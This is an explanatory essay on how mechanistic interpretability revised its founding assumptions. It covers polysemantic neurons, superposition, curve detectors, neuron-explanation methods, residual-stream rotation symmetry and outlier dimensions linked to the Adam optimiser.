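# How mechanistic interpretability revised its founding assumptions

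## What the field set out to do and what it assumed

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by breaking it into parts a person can understand. A neural network is a program that consists almost entirely of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically until the network does its task well, so nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Much other interpretability research studies which parts of an input influenced an output, while mechanistic interpretability studies what the network computes in between. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

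The field took its present form around 2020, starting from a few assumptions about what the basic parts of a neural network are. Researchers have since had to revise most of these assumptions. In late 2026 they are debating whether they were too quick to abandon the oldest one, that single neurons carry meaning.

### Neurons, directions and the residual stream

Networks compute in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For example, a layer with three neurons might take two pixels as input, the left one with brightness 2 and the right one with brightness 1. Each neuron has its own two weights, one for each input. It multiplies each input by the matching weight, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

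- Weights (1, 1) give 2 + 1 = 3, so the neuron outputs 3. It measures total brightness.
- Weights (1, −1) give 2 − 1 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. It fires when the left pixel is brighter.
- Weights (−1, 1) give −2 + 1 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0. It fires when the right pixel is brighter.

The layer's activation vector for this input is (3, 1, 0), a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

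That vector also contains some properties of the input that have no neuron of their own. For example, adding the outputs of the total-brightness and left-brighter neurons and subtracting the output of the right-brighter neuron gives 3 + 1 − 0 = 4, twice the brightness of the left pixel. The same calculation gives twice the left pixel's brightness for any pair of brightnesses. Its weights, (1, 1, −1), define a direction in the space. Researchers usually scale a direction to length one, here by dividing by √3, and measure the strength of a property by projecting the activation vector onto the scaled direction (4/√3, or about 2.3). A neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

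A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, though the field has never settled on an exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network has discovered and people have not. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

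Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer takes this stream as input and adds its output back in. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately and contain the neurons. Each neuron has output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream per unit of activation. Suppose a tiny stream holds (2, 1) and feeds the three neurons above, giving activations of 3, 1 and 0. If their output weights are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the layer adds 3·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) = (1, 3), and the stream becomes (3, 4).

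Real residual streams have hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but that is still far fewer than the number of neurons writing to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the neurons that have written to the stream by the middle of a 50-layer transformer outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

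### What it means to reverse-engineer a network

The same 2021 paper compares the work to turning a compiled program, a string of machine instructions, back into readable source code. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic who has done much to shape the field, extended the comparison in an informal note of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He matched a network's weights to the compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. A weight of 0.7 between two neurons is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what each neuron represents, just as the line of code y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for.

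A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Even a 10-by-10 image with only black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰, and each added pixel doubles the count. The weights, by contrast, are a finite description of what the network does on every input. But the activations, like the inputs, form a high-dimensional space. A person can follow a program because its memory divides into variables that make sense one at a time, and Olah argued that a network's activations must divide in some similar way for mechanistic interpretability to work at all. *Toy Models* calls this requirement decomposability. The field's other assumptions depend on it and are mostly guesses about how the activations divide.

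### Forerunners

None of those guesses was new in 2020. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained networks that assign each word a vector, and tested the vectors with arithmetic. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word, excluding those three, is "queen". This suggests that one direction in the space represents gender, but the result depends heavily on the exclusion, as Linzen (2016) showed in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. When the question words were left in, the nearest word was the one corresponding to "king" 93% of the time and the one corresponding to "woman" another 5%. For plurals, picking the nearest neighbour of the singular noun, with no arithmetic, was right 70% of the time. The full method still beat such shortcuts in every category,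 so the directions are probably real, but the famous example overstates the evidence for them.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared four copies of one image classifier, trained from different random starting weights, by pairing neurons whose outputs rose and fell together. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Some features appeared in every network, while others appeared in only one. Groups of neurons tended to span the same low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, but the individual neurons corresponded to different axes within those subspaces.

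Researchers already disagreed about whether single neurons deserve special attention. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activate a given neuron, did the same for random directions, and judged the two sets equally meaningful. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a count instead of judging by eye. They counted how many labelled visual concepts matched one of the 256 units in a late layer of an image classifier, then rotated the layer's axes at random and counted again. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer carries the same information (the next layer can undo the rotation). The count seems the better evidence, at least for that network. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which generated images to excite chosen neurons, reported that random directions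 often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did. It also showed a neuron that responded to both animal faces and car bodies, and suggested that neurons might not be the right units to study.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

What pulled these threads into a programme was an essay by a team at OpenAI, published in March 2020 in the online journal Distill. It opened a series with a simple plan: take InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, and go through it neuron by neuron. To justify spending that much effort on one network, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims:

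1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a part of the network, made up of features and the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The essay's word for this is universality.

Olah and colleagues labelled their claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was in the essay's words "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues thought it worth stating a strong version of an idea even at the risk of being as wrong as Schwann's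 third claim.

The researchers' evidence was uneven. Their evidence for features was detailed but came from hand-picked cases. One family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that excited one of these neurons, it gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation took over. The same family provided the best evidence for circuits. These neurons take input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the weights between matching orientations are positive along the shape of a curve. When the researchers set such weights by hand, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

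Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing a weight will do. Testing that prediction matters because it can turn out to be wrong.

"Zoom In" based its claim of universality on a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, that appeared in several image classifiers, and it called this evidence anecdotal. The research also depended less on universality than on the paper's other claims.

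### Five working assumptions

The three claims and the transformer work that followed contain five assumptions that researchers have since tested separately. Each assumption, if true, would make networks easier to interpret in a specific way.

A network would be easiest to interpret if each neuron had a single meaning, because the neurons would then be the network's variables and the reader would only have to name them. *Zoom In* claims that the typical neuron (or, in some cases, another direction) is understandable, but not that every neuron has a single meaning. A neuron with one meaning is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make the weights much harder to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

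Researchers expected the individual coordinates of the residual stream to be arbitrary. Every layer reads the stream and writes to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust all the weight matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Rotating the neurons of an MLP layer would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Researchers therefore said that an MLP layer has a privileged basis and the stream does not. If so, they could ignore the stream's coordinates and look for meaningful directions, or multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to see how the two connect. The rotation argument is correct about the architecture but doesn't account for the effects of training, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) called the prediction "false in practice" in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer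 Residual Stream*.

Superposition is a proposed reason why neurons would be polysemantic. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Picture three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. Such false signals are called interference, and ReLU removes these particular ones because they are negative. If two of the features are active at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore pays only when features are rarely active together. In spaces with many dimensions there is far more room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. For the reader, superposition is bad news with some consolation: the neurons are a jumble, but there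 are clean features underneath, and a suitable tool might recover them. The sparse autoencoder is the best-known attempt, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. (An entry is a latent, and whether latents match the network's own features is an open question.)

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each feature as a direction and that an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If features *f*₁ and *f*₂ have strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂ and directions *W*₁ and *W*₂, the vector is *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂. The features can be complicated functions of the input, but they must combine linearly in the activation vector. There is good reason to expect this, because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and so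 can detect a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. If the hypothesis holds, finding a feature means finding one vector, and measuring it takes one multiplication per coordinate and a sum.

This hypothesis also met early doubts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) observes that scaling up an activation vector can switch neurons in later layers on or off, even though the vector's direction stays the same. A cyclic quantity such as an angle might also need a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, instead of the line the hypothesis provides.

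If universality holds, and different networks learn the same features, then understanding one network makes the next easier to understand. *Zoom In* raises the possibility of a "periodic table of visual features". If networks learn different features, researchers have to pick a few important models and, as the essay puts it, hope those models stop changing every year.

### How the assumptions depend on one another

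In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues ordered several of these properties from least to most strict: decomposability, linearity, the absence of superposition, and the alignment of features with neurons. The table extends their ordering to all five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it presupposes | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons have single meanings | Linearity, a privileged basis, and little or no superposition | Features may still lie along other directions |
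| The stream's coordinates are arbitrary | Linear reading and writing, and training that favours no axis | Single coordinates need explaining too |
| Networks use superposition | Linearity, and more features than dimensions | Polysemantic neurons need another explanation |
| Features are directions | Decomposability | Some features have no neuron or direction to find, and superposition needs a new definition |
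| Different networks learn the same features | A way to identify features in each network | Each model needs its own study; the other assumptions can stand |

Linearity, the claim that features are directions, is the assumption the others depend on most. Any feature with its own neuron is a direction, and superposition describes how directions are arranged. The circuits claim depends in turn on these claims about features, because a circuit is only as meaningful as the features it connects.

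Superposition and polysemantic neurons are easy to confuse. *thoughts on toy models of superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but that polysemantic neurons are only suggestive evidence of superposition. For example, a layer might have three neurons and only two features, the brightness of each of two pixels. A neuron that tracks total brightness responds to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to represent each one separately.

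### Which of these were findings

Another LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, stresses that people had observed polysemantic neurons, which fire on unrelated things. Superposition was an explanation for this observation. *Toy Models* later demonstrated superposition in small networks with artificial data, but its summary says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that decomposability and linearity were widespread.

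In practice the field treated superposition as settled. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, note that most of today's tools work with learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words, and that few work with neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, broke with that consensus, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the original evidence for superposition.

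How much such a reversal matters depends on how the assumptions are used. Olah and colleagues offered their three claims both as statements about networks and as advice on how to think about them. The advice can be useful even if the statements are false, as long as it leads researchers to look where there is something to find. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, can't rely on a false statement just because it was useful in research. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped that a complete set of features might one day help support claims such as "a model will never lie", because people could then check everything the model represents. He called the idea vague and highly speculative. It would require the features to be the network's own, with none missing.

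## Single neurons and single meanings

*Zoom In* claimed that the typical neuron is understandable. Olah and colleagues based this on thousands of hours of looking at neurons in InceptionV1, but they knew that many researchers doubted it. A sceptic could always say that a supposed dog detector really responded to fur, or to something else common in photographs of dogs. The team therefore tried to settle the question for one family of neurons.

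### Testing the curve detectors

They chose the ten curve detectors in a layer called mixed3b. Nearly everyone accepts that networks contain edge detectors, and many people doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces. Curves fall in between. *Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence, four of which concern what makes the neurons fire:

- Images that a computer generates to excite one of these neurons as much as possible contain curves.
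- The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Drawings of curves excite it, while straight lines and sharp corners do so much less.
- Rotating a photograph excites the neurons in turn, as described earlier.

The other three concern the weights. First, the incoming weights can be read as a method for detecting curves. Second, the neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved things. Third, *Curve Circuits* (2021) found that the neurons with hand-set weights resembled the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

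These tests make up for one another's weaknesses. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve detector, 3b:379, show clocks, so photographs alone can't rule out that the neuron detects clocks. In a generated image, however, everything is there because it made the neuron fire more.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied neuron 3b:379 in the most detail. Some drawn curves activated it 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Almost all of the strongest activations came from photographs sorted as curves.

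The weak activations were harder to explain. Neuron 3b:379 fires on about 11% of image patches, usually weakly, and most of the patches that excite it weakly contain no obvious curve. Cammarata and colleagues argued that strong activations should count for more because they affect later layers more. If a neuron fires at strength 1 on 90 images and at strength 10 on another 10, the strong cases are only a tenth of the firings but supply 100 of the 190 units of total output, or 53%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The researchers attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and when they visualised what had driven the neuron, they found faint curves in many of the "no curve" images. They may well be right, but 45% is a large share to attribute to noise and error in what was probably the best-studied neuron in the field. The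 team had also expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months.

### Neurons for people and topics

The next year, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported much more abstract examples in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. One neuron in the part of CLIP that processes images fires for photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to Donald Trump. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated the Trump neuron to different degrees. Among those with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% related to Trump.

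To estimate how common interpretable neurons are, researchers sampled 50 from a neural network's last convolutional layer. They judged each neuron by the images generated to excite it, and by the dataset images and English words, rendered as pictures, that excited it most. They called 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had understandable parts, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

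"Interpretable" is a looser standard here than it was for curves. The Trump neuron also fires, more weakly, for Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and Goh and colleagues compared such neurons to topics. Whether a topic counts as a single meaning is partly a matter of taste. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. According to OpenAI's companion post, *Multimodal neurons*, CLIP can often identify a photograph of San Francisco, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They guessed that the information lay along a direction or on "some other more complex manifold".

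A neuron can also appear to have one meaning or several depending on whether researchers look at what activates it or at how it affects the output. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traced how neurons influence the output through later attention heads, and found that each neuron corresponded to several concepts, often unrelated, such as ships and cars.

### Cats, cars and dogs

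*Zoom In* also contains the best-known counterexample to single meanings. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which *Feature Visualization* had already shown in 2017, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron responds to some common factor, such as a resemblance between eyes and headlights, because the images generated to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things.

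The essay's other example was harder to dismiss as an accident of training. In the layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. It feeds into a number of neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of the car detector one would expect there. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing couldn't come from a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called the mixing "in some sense, deliberate" and attributed it to superposition, saying that cars and dogs can share neurons because they rarely appear together.

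This interpretation came from reading the weights in one circuit. The essay reports no experiment testing whether later layers can recover the car from the dog neurons, and in 2026 Cammarata changed his mind about these same examples.

### A meaning that changed with the dataset

The easiest way to guess a neuron's meaning is to look at the inputs that excite it most, and researchers relied heavily on this method for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable it was. They fed BERT, a language model from 2018, about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. The Quora sentences that most excited neuron 221 asked what various songs mean. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels,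 they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random draws, and noted any pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
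| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues explained this mainly by the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any line through a region tend to be neighbours, so they resemble one another.

The result is weaker evidence about neurons than its wording suggests, because a "neuron" here was one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence, not a hidden unit with its own nonlinear function. Nothing in the architecture makes those coordinates special, so we would expect them to do no better than random directions. The result does undermine the method, since ten similar sentences are very weak evidence of what a neuron means if a random direction yields them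 just as often. This objection doesn't apply to the curve detectors, because six other tests agree with the photographs.

Some of BERT's directions kept their meaning across collections of text. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs of a coordinate and a common word showed a trend in which the word became steadily more or less frequent along the coordinate, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this trend in all four collections, but chance alone would produce almost none.

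### Building networks with readable neurons

If ordinary training mixes meanings, perhaps a different design would keep them apart. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in a transformer's MLP layers with one that favours activity concentrated in a few neurons:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax takes the exponential of each entry in a list and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives large entries most of the weight. Multiplying each activation by its softmax weight can therefore shrink a vector more when it is spread over several neurons. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, but the first, which uses one neuron, becomes about (1.4, 0, 0, 0), while the second, which uses four, becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), with a length of only ½. Training should therefore push features onto neurons of their own.

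The team trained models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, each in an ordinary version and a SoLU version, and drew 60 neurons from each model. Some team members judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a judge spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages where it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers. In the 64-layer model, which had 50 billion parameters, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in a sample of 60.

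One neuron in a one-layer model fired on base64, the scrambled-looking text that often appears in web addresses. In a one-layer model, a neuron's effect on the output can be read directly from the weights, and this neuron's weights raised the probability of more mixed-case gibberish. In larger models, separate neurons fired on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them fired on the English word.

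With SoLU alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed size. But this partly undid the design, because LayerNorm can enlarge features that SoLU shrank for being spread over many neurons. The researchers took one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples of its firing. After LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations had nothing to do with either word. Someone who looked at the neurons only before LayerNorm could believe they understood the layer while missing much of what it passed on.

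Elhage and colleagues took the lost and recovered performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. They later grew more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, especially in a network designed to make strong activations easy to interpret.

### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2

A large model has too many neurons for a researcher to spend two minutes on each. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, GPT-4 received passages marked with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. Each explanation's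 score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The project covered all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A neuron with a low score may still have a single meaning, because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and because the neuron could stand for something that has no short description in English.

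High scores also turned out to be unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored 0.8 or more, a group that made up about 0.6% of the total. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that another model wrote to fit their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the collected text on which the neurons fired. The neuron for "days of the week", for instance, fired on a mention of Wednesday but not on one of Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

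The scoring method can easily miss explanations that are too broad. It used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires on "2000" but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the score drops only if one of the random passages contains "2001".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as their explanations imply. If a model stores the year in one neuron, replacing that neuron's activation with its value for another year should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence of such effects. The concepts also weren't confined to the neurons that GPT-4 had matched to them. A simple classifier that used 16 neurons with similar explanations scored 0.73 on a combined measure of the two kinds of error, compared with 0.69 for one that used 16 random neurons from the same layer.

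### From mixed neurons to the wrong unit

By the end of 2023 much of the field had concluded that neurons are the wrong unit for taking a network apart. The success rates alone don't establish this. The 76% for CLIP and the 35% for ordinary language models record what people thought of a neuron's strongest activations, while the 0.6% for GPT-2 XL required a machine-written phrase to predict activations token by token. To get from these results to the conclusion, one needs four further claims:

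1. The things a mixed neuron responds to have nothing in common. This looks right for 4e:55, but *Zoom In* also describes neurons that baffled the team until someone saw that they compare fine detail on one side with smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects. Some of the language-model neurons that defeated a judge in two minutes could be like that.
2. The network uses the extra responses. If a neuron's weak, off-topic firing hardly affects the output, its main meaning may be all that anyone needs. The performance that SoLU lost and LayerNorm restored suggests that the network does use activity spread across neurons, though only indirectly.
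3. The network has other units that do have single meanings. Mixed neurons don't guarantee this. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways to get them without superposition: features at right angles to one another that don't line up with neurons, features stored in a nonlinear way, and representations that don't consist of features at all.
4. Researchers can find those units, and they do better than neurons on the same tests. Random directions won't do. In BERT they only matched the coordinates, and in the image classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, randomly rotated axes did much worse than neurons.

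Until 2023 the fourth claim had the least evidence behind it. That October, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer. A single neuron in that transformer fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Gorton (2024) then returned to the early layers of InceptionV1 with the same tool, and found that at least some of the neurons nobody had been able to interpret were helping to represent interpretable features.

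## Whether the choice of coordinates is arbitrary

The BERT coordinates that were no easier to interpret than random directions came from a residual stream. In their 2021 paper on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues argued that nothing makes the stream's coordinates special, and that it makes little sense to study them one at a time as if they were neurons.

### The rotation argument

Layers read the stream and write to it only through matrices of weights. Call the stream *x*, a layer's reading weights *W*ᵢₙ, its writing weights *W*ₒᵤₜ, and whatever the layer does in between *f*. The layer changes the stream to

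*x* + *W*ₒᵤₜ *f*(*W*ᵢₙ *x*)

Now pick any rotation *R*. Its transpose, *R*ᵀ, is the opposite rotation, so *R*ᵀ*R* does nothing. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by *R*, and every matrix that reads from it by *R*ᵀ. The stream then holds *Rx*, and the layer changes it to

*Rx* + *RW*ₒᵤₜ *f*(*W*ᵢₙ*R*ᵀ*Rx*) = *R*(*x* + *W*ₒᵤₜ *f*(*W*ᵢₙ *x*))

The function *f* receives the same numbers as before, and the new stream is the old one rotated. The same is true at every later layer. The last matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, undoes the rotation, so the two networks give the same output for every input.

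For example, a quarter turn anticlockwise changes the small stream from earlier, (2, 1), to (−1, 2). It also changes the first neuron's input weights from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), so that neuron still outputs 1 + 2 = 3, and the other two still output 1 and 0. With the output weights turned as well, the layer adds (−3, 1), and the stream becomes (−4, 3), which is the earlier result, (3, 4), after the same quarter turn.

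The activations inside an MLP layer don't have this freedom. For example, rotating the vector (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which then rotates to (0.71, 0.71). The order matters because ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, and rotating a vector changes its coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. In a transformer, they counted only the tokens, the attention patterns and the MLP activations as having one. A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features line up with the axes, but without one, according to Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models*, it makes no sense to ask whether they do.

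LayerNorm complicates the argument. Each time a layer reads the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides the vector by its spread, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale and adds a learned constant. The division treats all directions alike, since rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The other steps depend on the axes, but they are fixed in a finished network. The 2021 paper merges them into the next layer's weights, after which one can rotate the stream as before. During training the scales are still separate numbers, one per axis, so LayerNorm could in principle make the axes special.

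### The older dispute over random directions

Even where the architecture singles out the axes, researchers disagreed about whether features line up with them. Szegedy and colleagues studied AlexNet, an early image classifier, and networks that classify handwritten digits. In AlexNet, one random direction picked out white dogs and another picked out dogs with brown heads. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning belongs to the space as a whole, not to individual units.

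Bau and colleagues tested this against a second hypothesis by rotating a layer's axes. If readable concepts lie along most directions, rotation should change which concepts appear but not how many. The number should fall if such concepts are rare and training has placed them on single units. The full rotation removed 80% of the distinct concepts, and in a series of partial rotations, the count fell further as the rotation grew.

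The two studies used different standards. Szegedy and colleagues asked only whether the top few images for a direction resembled one another, a standard that random directions in BERT also met. Bau and colleagues took the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations over a whole collection of images and checked whether they fell on regions that people had labelled with a concept. The required overlap was low, just over 4% of the combined area, but the same threshold applied before and after the rotation. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which proposes another such test, describes an emerging consensus that networks have some tendency to align with their neurons, but also calls the question "far from concluded".

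None of this threatened the claim about the residual stream, where the architecture gives features no reason to align with anything.

### Outlier dimensions

Work on model compression challenged the assumption that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Engineers make models cheaper to run through quantisation, which stores their numbers with fewer bits. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate.

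These outliers can ruin compression. Four bits allow only 16 different values. If one coordinate is 100 and the rest are around 1, the 16 values have to be about 14 apart to reach 100, and every coordinate smaller than 7 gets rounded to zero.

Outlier coordinates were a puzzle for interpretability. If the axes are arbitrary, even a very strong feature should point in a random direction and spread over all *d* coordinates, contributing roughly 1/√*d* of its size to each, or about 1/36 in a stream with 1,280 dimensions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues studied a model of that width with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, they found 20 to 60 coordinates whose values went above 6 or below −6 at least once in a batch of test text.

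Since the cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, a standard measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of ((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)⁴

Here *μ* is the mean of the numbers and *σ* their standard deviation. Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. A list of 99 zeros and a single 10 has a kurtosis of about 98.

If the axes are arbitrary, the coordinates of an activation vector should have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a bell curve. Drawing each coordinate from a bell curve and then rescaling gives a random direction. If every feature has a direction like that, an activation vector is a weighted sum of such draws, so its coordinates also follow a bell curve. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which indicates more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. After a random rotation, the same activations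 had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so the extreme values appear only along the network's own axes.

This test can show that the axes are special, but it can't rule that out. If the features' strengths followed a bell curve, the kurtosis could be 3 even with every feature on an axis.

### Looking for the cause

Elhage and colleagues tested two obvious candidates for what had broken the symmetry. The first was LayerNorm. They replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the average and has one learned scale for the whole vector, so it treats every direction the same. The model performed just as well, and its extreme values were, if anything, slightly worse.

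The second was rounding error. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and lose digits when they add a large number to a small one, so a network might do better by keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model hardly changed its performance. The change was much smaller than the differences between models trained from different random starting points.

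Rounding could still matter during training, so the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and undid it when it wrote back. In the other, each read and write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, and the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in both.

In the model with a shared rotation, however, the extreme values reappeared once the vectors were rotated into the coordinates that the layers' weights used. In the model with independent rotations, only small traces of them remained. The outliers therefore seem to form when many layers work in the same coordinates, and the network doesn't need them to perform well.

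That left the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The simplest kind, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates the gradient, which is how much the error changes with each weight, and moves the weights in proportion to it. Adam, long the standard choice for language models, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the usual size of that weight's gradient.

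This division depends on the axes, much as ReLU does. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam's first step is also (1, 0), ignoring the overall step size. Rotating the problem by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (0.71, 0.71). Adam now divides each entry by its own size and steps by (1, 1), whereas rotating the original step would give (0.71, 0.71). With SGD, the result is the same whether the rotation comes before or after the step.

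The Adam optimizer would explain why the extreme values followed the coordinates of the weights. But Elhage and colleagues arrived at this explanation by eliminating others. They never trained a model without Adam, and they said they couldn't rule out some further mechanism.

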